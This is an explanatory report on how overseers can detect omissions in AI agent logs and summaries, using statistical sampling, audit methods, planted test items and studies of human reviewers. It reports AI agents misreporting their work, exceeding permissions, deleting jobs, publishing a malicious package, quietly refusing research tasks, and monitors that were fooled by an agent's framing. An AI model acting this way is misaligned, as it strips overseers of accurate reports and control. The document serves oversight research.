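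The best version removed only 31% of the steps on average when set to keep the decisive error in 80% of records. It worked by cutting steps from the end. The model that scored the steps was hardly better than chance at finding errors in a separate test on mathematics problems, and a more elaborate scoring method did no better on the real records. Most of the reduction was probably possible because decisive errors in this set tend to occur early. If an agent behaved well for five hours and then switched off an alert, cutting from the end would remove the step where it did so.

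The method also assumes that each record contains a single decisive error and that someone already knows the agent failed. These assumptions suit a developer debugging a crash, but an overseer often has a record of a task that succeeded, with all tests passed, and has to find out whether anything went wrong along the way.

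## Why high recall can coexist with the loss of a decisive fact

Recall counts every relevant item equally, so a process can have high recall and still lose the one item that would have changed the overseer's decision. Suppose the triage of the 100,000 agent records improves, and the 1,000 records it flags now include 475 of the 500 relevant ones, for a recall of 95%. If 490 of the relevant records show agents working around minor permission errors and the other ten show agents switching off security alerts, the 25 records the triage missed could include all ten of those.

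A team could weight recall by importance instead. If one record matters as much as the other 499 combined, and the triage misses it but finds 475 of the rest, weighted recall is 475/998, or 48%. But the team can't calculate that figure without already knowing about the missing record.

### What it takes to rule out a single miss

Suppose one relevant record remains in a discard pile of N0 records, and a team reads T of them at random. The chance that the team reads the relevant one is T/N0, so the team has to read 95% of the pile for a 95% chance of finding it.

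If m relevant records remain, the chance that the sample misses them all is about (1 − T/N0)^m. Setting this to 5% gives the share of the pile that the team has to read:

T/N0 = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| To rule out this many missed records or more | Share of the pile to read | Records to read out of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94,050 |
| 2 | 78% | about 76,900 |
| 5 | 45% | about 44,600 |
| 10 | 26% | about 25,600 |
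| 100 | 3% | about 2,900 |

In each row, the team must also find nothing relevant in what it reads. A better design would hardly help, because the lower bound that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved applies to any audit in which the team doesn't know where to look.

To be 95% confident that none of 1,000 summaries has a serious omission, people would have to check 950 of them against their sources. Sampling is therefore a practical way to show that serious omissions are rare, but not that there are none.

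### How lawyers deal with important misses

Courts expect only a reasonable and proportionate search. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2014 New York ruling that no one "could or should expect perfection" from such a large document production. A party can therefore meet this standard and still miss the document that would have decided the case.

Lawyers do ask how important the missed documents are, though. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, health insurers sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens over drug prices, and in 2023 the special master, Maura Grossman, had to assess whether the insurers had handed over enough documents. The order included a validation worksheet for estimating the "quantity and quality (i.e., materiality)" of the relevant documents that the review had found and missed (quoted in Ahmadia et al.).

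According to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023), the insurers had to draw eight random samples, 6,000 documents in all, and have experts label them blind. Grossman rejected Walgreens' proposed check, which would have required reading 86,072 documents, as "unduly burdensome, overly complex". Even that larger check could easily have missed a particular document. Boehning and Toal's *Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (2026) reports that the insurers had applied their software to nearly three million documents. A random sample of 86,072 of those would include any given document about 3% of the time, and a random sample of 6,000 about 0.2%.

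Counting misses is also easier than judging their importance. In a September 2023 email, filed in court the next year, Grossman (2024) sent the parties' lawyers the completed worksheet, which consisted of summary tables and estimates of the number and proportion of relevant documents, with the supporting calculations. The email doesn't mention materiality.

People can judge the importance of a missed document only if it turns up in the sample. The improved triage leaves 25 relevant records among 99,000 discards. A team that reads 2,000 of the discards at random has a 60% chance of finding none of the 25, and only a 2% chance of reading any particular one.

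### Whether missed documents are usually marginal

Missed documents would matter less if most were marginal or repeated what the review had already found. One reason to expect this is that review software should usually rank documents highly when they deal directly with the subject of a request. In *Da Silva Moore*, which Ahmadia and colleagues describe as the first case to approve machine learning for document review, the court expected a trained system to show a "clear drop off from highly relevant to marginally relevant" documents.

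Business documents also repeat one another. eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022) describes a dispute over whether some defendants' search terms had missed relevant documents. The special master thought those terms had probably captured many of the documents that the disputed extra terms would have found. The plaintiffs also wanted the software-assisted review to continue until two successive batches contained few relevant documents, none of them new or more than marginally relevant. That rule accounts for importance, but only among documents that the software ranks high enough for someone to read.

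Some evidence supports the argument. Grossman and Cormack cite their own 2015 simulation study, in which continuous learning reached high recall both overall and for each category of relevant documents. In the emergency-department study described earlier, a doctor judged that only two of the AI's many omissions could lead to permanent harm. Most misses may well be minor, but not necessarily all of them.

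Grossman and Cormack themselves warn against relying on recall for this reason. They suggest that perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical case are similar to one another and may be only marginally important, while a few very important ones may look quite different. They say a review that systematically leaves out those few is deficient, whatever its recall.

Some of the documents that the insurers missed in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* were important. In August 2022 the insurers had produced fewer than 18,000 documents and told the court that their production was substantially complete. Walgreens then identified documents that some of the insurers had produced in a related case against CVS, another pharmacy chain, but not in this one. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026), the insurers conceded that their software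 had scored these documents below its 64-point threshold. By March 2023 they had produced more than 280,000 further documents and again declared the production substantially complete. The parties then found another 77,003 documents using a correction procedure that Grossman designed. Boehning and Toal report that the insurers called some of the previously unproduced documents "material misses".

The first production is weak evidence about high-recall reviews, because it contained only about 5% of the documents eventually produced. The second is more informative, because by March 2023 the insurers had produced roughly 80% of the eventual total, the top of the range given in the Broiler Chicken order as consistent with an adequate review. But it isn't clear whether the "material misses" were still missing then. The figure of 77,003 also depends on Walgreens's labels, which the insurers called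 too generous, though the judge rejected that complaint.

Wood (2026) reports in *Late Emails Undercut BCBS Pricing Suit, Walgreens Says* that Walgreens has asked for new sanctions against one insurer and its subsidiary, alleging that they failed to produce key emails. If the allegation is true, important documents were still missing after years of court supervision.

The argument is weaker still for an overseer of AI agents, partly because agent records may repeat one another less. If five e-mails mention the same meeting and the software has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it will miss all five only about three times in ten million. Real misses are less independent because copies share the same wording, but repetition still makes it less likely that all five are missed. An agent's switching off an alert, however, may appear in only one record, and a triage with 95% recall has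 at least a 5% chance of missing that record if it is no easier to find than the others.

The most important agent records may also be the least typical. In a lawsuit, a document request specifies the subject, so the central documents often contain the words that the software has learned to look for. An overseer, however, may care most about a kind of behaviour that nobody has seen before, and the monitor may give that behaviour a low score because it has no examples of it.

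Walgreens could also compare the insurers' production with the CVS documents. An overseer rarely has a second set of records that shows what the first should contain.

### How auditors give large amounts a better chance

Financial auditors have a similar problem. A company's accounts may contain thousands of small invoices and a few very large ones, and a random sample of invoices will probably miss most of the large ones. International Standard on Auditing 530, on audit sampling, describes a solution called value-weighted selection. The auditor samples individual units of money and examines the invoice that contains each one. When auditors also state their conclusion as an amount of money, the method is called monetary-unit sampling.

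Suppose a company lists 10,000 invoices worth $10 million in total. An auditor picks 300 of those 10 million dollars at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to. On each draw, a $100,000 invoice is 1,000 times as likely to come up as a $100 one.

If the auditor finds no overstated invoices in this sample, she can be 95% confident that overstated invoices contain at most 1% of the dollars, and therefore that the total overstatement is at most about $100,000. A clean sample of 300 invoices, each with the same chance of selection, would show only that at most 1% of the invoices are overstated, and those 100 invoices could include the largest.

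Auditors often choose the dollars at a fixed interval instead. To select 300 dollars from $10 million, they pick a random starting point and take every 33,333rd dollar after it. This guarantees that they select every invoice of $33,333 or more.

Under AS 2315, the American standard on audit sampling, auditors should individually examine any item for which they consider the risk of sampling unacceptable. One example is an item in which an error could by itself exceed the total error the auditor will tolerate.

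### Sampling records by risk

An oversight team can use risk scores in place of dollars. If record i has score w_i and the scores in the discard pile add up to W, each draw selects that record with probability

p_i = w_i / W

If one of 10,000 discarded records has 1% of the total score, 100 times the average, the chance that 300 draws weighted by score all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A uniform sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time.

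The team can't read the number of missed records directly from such a sample, because high-scoring records turn up too often. It corrects for this with inverse-probability weights, which give each relevant record it draws a weight of 1 divided by its expected number of appearances in the sample. With n draws, the estimated number of relevant records in the pile is

M̂ = (1/n) × Σ (over the n draws) y_i / p_i

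where y_i is 1 if the record drawn is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A record that appears in several draws counts each time.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many samples. On any one draw, record i comes up with probability p_i and contributes y_i / p_i, so its average contribution is p_i × y_i / p_i = y_i. Summing y_i over the pile gives the true number of relevant records. In the example, the record with 1% of the total score comes up three times on average in 300 draws and counts as a third of a record each time. A record with an average score comes up about 0.03 times and counts as 33 records when it does.

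The calculation requires every record to have some chance of selection. If the monitor gives a record a score of zero, the team will never draw it, and no weight can correct for that.

Unbiased estimates can also be nearly useless. Suppose the only missed record has a tenth of the average score. In 99.7% of samples, the team won't draw it and will estimate that no records were missed. In the other 0.3%, the team will estimate that 333 were missed. These estimates average to the correct value of 1, but no single estimate is close to it.

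### When the AI that missed the record sets the risk score

Sampling invoices in proportion to their recorded value works well for finding overstatements because that value limits the possible loss. An invoice recorded at $100 can't be overstated by more than $100. A risk score doesn't limit the possible harm, since a record with a low score may contain the most harmful action in the set.

Auditors have the same difficulty with amounts that are too low. If a company records a $100,000 debt as $100, the error reduces the debt's chance of selection to a thousandth of what it should be. If the company leaves the debt out, the auditor can't select it at all. Auditors therefore look for missing debts in other places, such as the company's payments after the end of the year.

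An AI that misses a record may make the same kind of mistake when it assigns that record a risk score. The documents that Walgreens found had been missed because the software scored them too low. If the insurers had used the same scores to weight a validation sample, those documents would have been less likely to be selected than higher-scored documents in the pile. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend occasionally sampling low-ranked documents because the model may give some relevant ones low scores throughout a review. Scores from a different AI will help only if the second AI doesn't overlook the same things.

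A weighted sample of 300 misses a single record with a tenth of the average score 99.7% of the time, and a uniform sample misses it 97% of the time. This small difference becomes large for a group of such records. If the monitor has given 100 relevant records a tenth of the average score each, together they have only 0.1% of the total score, so a weighted sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing all of them, compared with about 5% for a uniform sample.

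The team can reduce this problem by weighting records by what the agent could have affected, not by how suspicious they look to the monitor. It could give more weight to records in which the agent changed permissions, deleted data or had access to customers' accounts. The systems involved may log these facts automatically, so the weights need not depend on the monitor's judgement or the agent's description of its own work. Such weights are closer to an invoice's recorded value, though an agent can still do harm in ways the team didn't expect.

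### Giving every record a minimum chance

A team can also guarantee each record a minimum chance of selection by making a share λ of the draws uniform and the rest weighted. In a pile of N records, the probability for each draw becomes

p_i = (1 − λ) × w_i / W + λ / N

The next table shows how often 300 draws from a pile of 10,000 records would miss one particular record, and how often they would miss all 100 underrated records.

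| How the team chooses the draws | Misses a record with 1% of the total score | Misses a record with a tenth of the average score | Misses all 100 underrated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by score | 5% | 99.7% | 74% |
| 80% by score, 20% uniform | 9% | 99.2% | 43% |
| Half by score, half uniform | 22% | 98.4% | 19% |
| All uniform | 97% | 97% | 5% |

The minimum rate does little to catch a single underrated record, which every design in the table almost always misses. It is useful for detecting a whole group of records that the AI underrates. It also makes the estimate less erratic. With half the draws uniform, a relevant record with a tenth of the average score counts as about 61 records when drawn, down from 333.

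Making half the draws uniform lowers the chance of catching the high-scoring record, unless the team reads more. Reducing the chance of missing that record to 5% then takes 592 draws instead of 300. At 20 minutes a record, the extra 292 draws take up to 97 hours.

When only a few records have very high scores, the team can do better by following the auditors' rule of checking every item too important to leave to chance. Suppose 50 records each have at least 1% of the total score. The team reads all 50, then draws 250 of the remaining 9,950 uniformly at random. It still reads only 300 records, but it can't miss any of the 50, and its chance of missing all 100 underrated records is about 8%, both of which improve on the half-and-half design. If 1,000 records had high scores, reading them all would take too long, and the team would need weighted draws again.

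Targeted searches can cover the whole pile with less reading. Grossman and Cormack recommend running extra keyword searches on the discarded documents to find as many different kinds of relevant document as possible. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2023 case, *Deal Genius v. O2Cool*, in which results from one additional search term raised doubts about an elusion test. An oversight team could search all 99,000 discarded records for the commands that switch off security alerts. If the team knows every such command and the logs are complete, it will find even a single case without reading 95% of the pile. Grossman and Cormack point out, though, that these searches work when people can anticipate what the hard-to-find items look like.

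## Omissions that the sample cannot reveal

Even a team that searches all 99,000 discarded records can find only what someone recorded and what a reader or a search can recognise, so a correctly run test can still miss an omission. Perhaps nobody logged the action, or the action matters only in combination with other records. The AI that checks the summaries may overlook the same facts as the AI that wrote them, or an agent may leave something out when it reports on its own work.

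### Items that never entered the collection

A validation sample can't reveal relevant documents that were excluded from the collection it was drawn from. In an example from Forrest's article for ACEDS, search terms find 50% of the relevant documents, and technology-assisted review then finds 70% of those. End-to-end recall is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, but a sample of the documents that matched the search terms would give an estimate of about 70%. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. Forrest calls 50% a generous estimate for search terms.

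Multiplying is correct only if the team measured the 70% on documents that had matched the search terms. These documents contain the expected words, so the software may recognise them more easily than others. Recall measured on another collection could be too high or too low.

Lawyers can sample the documents that their search terms rejected, but overseers cannot sample actions that nobody logged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use or covering it with automated monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped the usual permission checks. These were not monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number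 of computing jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Traffic that a company stores but does not monitor is less of a problem. According to ai.rud.is, a monitor checks only 0.2% of one category of Anthropic's internal traffic. If the company keeps the other 99.8%, a team can add it to the discard pile and sample it like the rest.

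Teams can also lose records while tidying their data. Dubois and colleagues describe removing incomplete runs when preparing logs for analysis, and the code in their worked example keeps only runs marked as complete. This is sensible for measuring how many problems a model can solve, but an overseer may care most about a run that ended early because someone stopped the agent while it was doing damage. The team should count the records its clean-up removes and sample them too.

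To find missing records, people need a second source to compare the collection with. Forrest suggests that lawyers look for clues such as gaps in the dates, reports that other documents mention but nobody produced, and participants in relevant e-mails whose files nobody collected. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's document, proposes a similar check for AI agents, in which a separate service issues a receipt for each task before it starts and software later matches the receipts with the logs. If there are 100,000 receipts and 98,700 records, the team knows that 1,300 records are missing and which tasks they belong to.

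Receipts work only for tasks the service knows about. In Anthropic's incident, the service would have needed to issue receipts for the sub-agents as well as for the agent that started them. A team can get some protection by also comparing its logs with records kept for other reasons, such as bills for computing time.

### Records that matter only together

Suppose that on Monday an agent copies a table of customers' addresses into a shared folder to test a report. On Thursday another agent gives an outside contractor access to the same folder so the contractor can fix a chart. Each record looks routine, but together they show that the contractor could read the addresses.

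A reviewer who judges each record on its own will mark both as irrelevant, which is correct by that standard. The team would miss the exposure even if it read all 99,000 discarded records this way. The statistical tests share this limitation because they count relevant items one by one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, for example, define relevance as a fixed yes-or-no property of each item.

A random sample of 300 discards has about a one in 109,000 chance of including the two records, and the reader would still have to connect them. The team could sample pairs of records instead, but 99,000 records form about 4.9 billion pairs. Even if 300 random pairs were all harmless, about 49 million of the rest could still be relevant.

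A more practical method is to group records that share something, such as a folder, account or project, and judge each group as a whole. Suppose the discards form 2,000 groups of about 50 records. If the team reads 299 random groups and finds nothing relevant, it can be 95% confident that at most about 20 groups are relevant. But that means reading nearly 15,000 records. The team also has to choose the right kind of group. Grouping by folder would put Monday's and Thursday's records together, while grouping by agent would separate them.

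An AI system can read far more groups than people can. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or access keys against its customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers' agreements have allowed no retention, which leaves no earlier requests to compare. Even with 30 days of data, a pattern that develops over several months would be hard to see.

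Anthropic's method of summarising a user's summaries together is one way to look for such patterns, but it works only if the first summaries keep the right details. A summary of Monday's record would probably leave out the folder's name, because nothing had yet made it important. The team should therefore store the names of files, accounts and systems separately from the summaries, so that software can match them across records.

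Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking for patterns in whole populations of transcripts, such as a change that appears after a certain date. Counting how often agents change permissions each week, for instance, covers every logged record and doesn't require anyone to judge whether each change matters. The count would rise noticeably if agents began giving dozens of contractors access, but hardly at all if they gave it to only one.

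### When the checker overlooks the same facts

Suppose a summariser omits 5% of salient facts. A second model reads the full records to look for omissions, and it overlooks 10% of salient facts. If the two models' misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, of the facts escape both. But if the checker overlooks 60% of the facts that the summariser omitted, 3% escape, six times as many. For 1,000 salient facts, the figures are:

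| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the summariser omits | 50 | 50 |
| Omitted facts the checker also overlooks | 5 | 30 |
| Other facts the checker overlooks | 95 | 70 |
| Checker's overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of facts that escape both | 0.5% | 3% |

The checker's overall miss rate is 10% in both columns, so measuring it on a random set of facts won't reveal the blind spot. The team has to measure it on facts that the summariser omitted, and people have to find those facts without the checker's help. If they go through 1,000 salient facts, they will find about 50 omissions. If the checker overlooks 30 of these 50, its miss rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The margin is wider if several of the omissions come from the same summary.

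More checkers may not help much. Suppose 28 of the 50 omitted facts are of a kind that no available model recognises, and each checker independently misses 10% of the other 22. One checker leaves about 30 facts undiscovered, two leave about 28, and ten still leave 28.

In the security-alert study described earlier, the five approaches shared far more misses than they would have if their errors were independent. But all five used the same model, so the study doesn't show how much less correlated errors would be between models from different developers.

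A checker can also adopt a mistake from the text it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning after the event, on the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and 15 systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitors accepted this and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

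Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. They were the same model, so what a checker reads may matter as much as who built it. This suggests giving one checker only the commands and their results, although the experiment didn't test a monitor. Another checker should still read the reasoning, because an agent sometimes mentions a problem only there.

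A team that wants a second summary for comparison should use a model from a different developer, write its instructions separately and not show it the first summary. Reviewers can then look up the facts that appear in only one of the two summaries. This way of finding omissions takes little work, but two summaries can agree and still be incomplete. As with the monitor and the employees in the capture–recapture example, both models may find the obvious facts and miss the subtle ones.

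### When an agent reports on its own work

Developers often let an agent summarise its own work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted, although its reasoning just before the report mentioned the deletion.

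The omitted fact was therefore in the record, and people who compare reports with full records can find omissions like this. If 2% of reports are seriously misleading, a random sample of 149 sessions has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the reviewers have to read the record before the report, as in any omission test.

The 2% is also a share of all sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a serious failure and the agents' reports misrepresent 20 of these, the rate is 2% overall but 40% among the sessions that the overseer most needs to know about. Omissions can concentrate there even when an agent isn't deceptive. For example, an agent that wrongly considers a deleted test unimportant may not mention the deletion. A team should therefore calculate the omission rate separately for sessions in which its own reviewers found a failure.

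Zhang also found agents that falsely claimed another agent had reviewed and approved their work. An overseer who relies on such a review should get the verdict from the reviewing agent's own record.

An omission can be work that agents chose not to do, as in an episode from Anthropic's Risk Report. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes a safety experiment in which several Claude agents looked for training data that seems harmless but makes a model misaligned. They shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. One agent objected to inventing new techniques, limited itself to refining existing ones and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The researchers mostly watched the scores, datasets and summaries, and learned of the refusals three days later.

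Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, confirms that Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and that Anthropic discovered this only after three days, when someone reviewed the notebook. The commentary adds that the automated scores had continued to look normal and that someone opened the notebook because progress was slower than expected, but Mowshowitz mentions neither detail. The episode is therefore good evidence that overseers can miss a refusal for days, but weaker evidence that they missed it because the scores looked normal.

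A random sample of the datasets would probably not have revealed the refusals, since each dataset was a real result of work the agents were still doing. Reading a few pages of the notebook would have revealed them, because the agents had written down their decision and their reasons. Mowshowitz suspects a failure of process, and perhaps also of trust, and argues that a model that is going to refuse needs to be free to say so. Nobody would have had to find the refusals in a notebook if the agents had been able to report them directly to a person.

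The episode also bears on one of the main claims in Anthropic's Risk Report, that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance spread over much of a model's work) is likely to be mitigated. According to the commentary, this claim relies partly on researchers noticing severe delays and remaining sceptical of what models produce. People did discover this refusal, which gives the claim some support, but it took them three days in a small experiment where the agents had written down what they were doing.

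### Planted test items

A team can test whether summaries omit a particular kind of event by planting examples of it in the logs. For instance, it could insert an entry about a disabled security alert into copies of real agent logs, have the AI summarise them and count how many summaries mention the alert. The team already knows what it planted, so nobody has to read the logs. It can also test for events so rare that a random sample would almost never include one.

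The zero-miss bound applies here too. If 299 summaries of randomly chosen logs all mention the planted alert, the team can be 95% confident that the summariser omits at most 1% of such alerts. To test five kinds of event and be 95% confident that the 1% limit holds for all of them, the team needs 459 planted entries of each kind, or 2,295 in total. A computer can insert the entries and do most of the checking.

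These limits cover only the kinds of item that the team chose to plant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's stress-test certificates hold only "against declared perturbation mechanisms", meaning the types of alteration that the auditor specified. In the example, the mechanism is the procedure that inserts the disabled alert. The result provides no limit on how often summaries omit a change to administrator rights, or even an alert that an agent disabled in a way the procedure doesn't imitate.

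Suppose a share u of all salient facts belongs to kinds that nobody planted, and the summariser omits at most a share b of the other facts. In the worst case, it omits every fact of the unplanted kinds, so

recall ≥ (1 − u) × (1 − b)

With u at 20% and b at 1%, guaranteed recall is 79%, and planting more items can't raise it above 80%. The team can't learn u from planted items, because u depends on which events actually occur. The team also has to assume that the summariser omits real facts no more often than planted ones, which may be false if the planted entries are unusually clear or all use the same wording.

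Anthropic had the same problem when testing its models' behaviour. Before the incidents, it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one, and says other gaps probably remain. Past incidents make useful test items because they include details nobody would have thought to invent, but they too cover only what has already happened.

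Planted items are especially good at showing that a safeguard has completely stopped working. A setting disabled both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms for nearly a year, and the lack of warnings looked normal. A single planted violation on an affected platform would have exposed the fault. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly inserting known violations and treating any that go undetected as a failure of the safeguard.

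As GovAI's criticism of Anthropic's monitor tests implies, the team has to follow each planted item all the way to the overseer. The team also needs a private list of the plants so it can remove them before counting or acting on real problems.

### Questions to the record and to the agent

An overseer can ask fixed questions about every record instead of relying on whatever a summary includes. For example, did the agent change any permissions, switch off a warning, or delete anything it had not created? A model can answer each question from the full record and cite the relevant lines. A decisive fact is then less likely to get lost among less important ones, but the overseer still has to think of the right questions.

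When there are too many records for a model to read at once, it usually answers from a small set of passages that a search system has retrieved. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the elusion test also works for this retrieval step. Each item is then a question paired with a passage, and the discard pile holds every pair whose passage the system did not retrieve for that question. People sample these pairs and check whether any passage was needed to answer its question correctly. Pairs with a needed passage may be very rare, so estimating recall for each question can be more useful than putting one limit on the whole pile. The test doesn't cover cases in which the system retrieves the right passage but the model's answer omits or contradicts it.

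An overseer can also question the agent that did the work. When Anthropic tried this after its incidents, an internal research model acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that its actions might have had real consequences, but its answers were inconsistent. It was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An agent's answers can therefore suggest where to look in the record, but a denial is weak evidence that nothing happened.

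### Reading the raw records

The checks above look for things that somebody has already thought of, but people who read complete records can notice something new. Dubois and colleagues began reading transcripts because a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks. They found that agents were refusing to carry out important steps, often because the agents considered the steps too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. If the team had started with that search, it could have concluded that refusals were rare.

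They recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more of them. They also suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths and looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Reading only the beginning and end would be a poor choice for the six-hour database move, because the agent disabled the alert in the fourth hour. Searching for changes to permissions or security settings and reading a few steps on either side would be quicker than reading the whole log, and much more likely to find the disabled alert.

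Raw records also contain the agent's own account, in its written reasoning. Anthropic's first report on its security incidents described them as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had referred to the internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

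Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that its reward system had access to the model's reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. With that access, a model may learn to write reasoning that earns a better score. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. Reviewers should therefore judge what an agent did from its commands and their results, and use its reasoning mainly to work out why.

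People can read only a small number of complete records. If they read 20 at random each week, their weekly chance of seeing a kind of event is 64% if it occurs in 5% of records, but only 2% if it occurs in one record in 1,000. The reading is still worthwhile, because when they find a new kind of problem, they can plant examples of it, add a fixed question about it or search the whole collection for it.

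## What people do with a summary that has passed its checks

An omission test counts a fact as delivered once it appears in the summary, but the overseer still has to notice it, understand why it matters and act on it. How facts are presented can affect this even when none are missing. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes an experiment in which some groups received the same facts, either as an AI digest or as links to sources. People who used AI reported spending less time with sources, and they wrote shorter and less factual advice.

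### How often people miss errors in finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants could reread the requirements, test the code and question the agent, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

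Participants' confidence was almost no help in detecting missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence predicted success no better than before.

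Participants did some extra checking of the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but it addressed a risk specific to the task in only 40 and exposed the defect in only 35. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. An overseer could similarly read that an agent disabled an alert and not realise that this matters.

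Doctors also miss errors in AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors, and according to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address them.

Review can work much better than this. The 2026 review *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to find. Unlike a doctor who was at the consultation, an overseer usually can't check the summary against their own memory of what the agent did.

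### A faster review that found no more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent. In the first, 12 people used an existing display that listed the agent's steps and summarised groups of them. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

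In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three new kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can make a mistake within a step that looks sensible in outline.

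The third study compared the original display with a new interface that linked a checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
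| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, but there were only 11 such cases in each condition, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

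Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks misled participants. The interface showed one beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when it had not been. They also note that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have evened out accuracy between the two versions. People would probably put in less effort in everyday use.

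### The shortcuts that experienced overseers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers described how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before an agent starts, draft plans with it and review the result, but they rarely watch it work.

When developers review an agent's work, they take four shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, accept passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd, and trust the agent in areas they don't know well. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak reassurance if both agents overlook the same facts. Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line of code intended for a larger system.

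Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and no overseer could work without some of them. But the last one means people may rely on a summary most when they are least able to judge it. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks give people more to skim.

### Experiments that come close to varying an omission

No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions human overseers make from AI summaries with and without a decisive fact. None seems to have tested whether overseers check more when told a summariser's measured omission rate.

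The closest study is *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), which hired 149 freelance writers to produce 595 short summaries of scientific studies. Some writers could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly. Others could earn one if a reader clicked for more or expected the summary to be widely shared. Summaries written for clicks or shares contained less information about the research but did not contain more false information.

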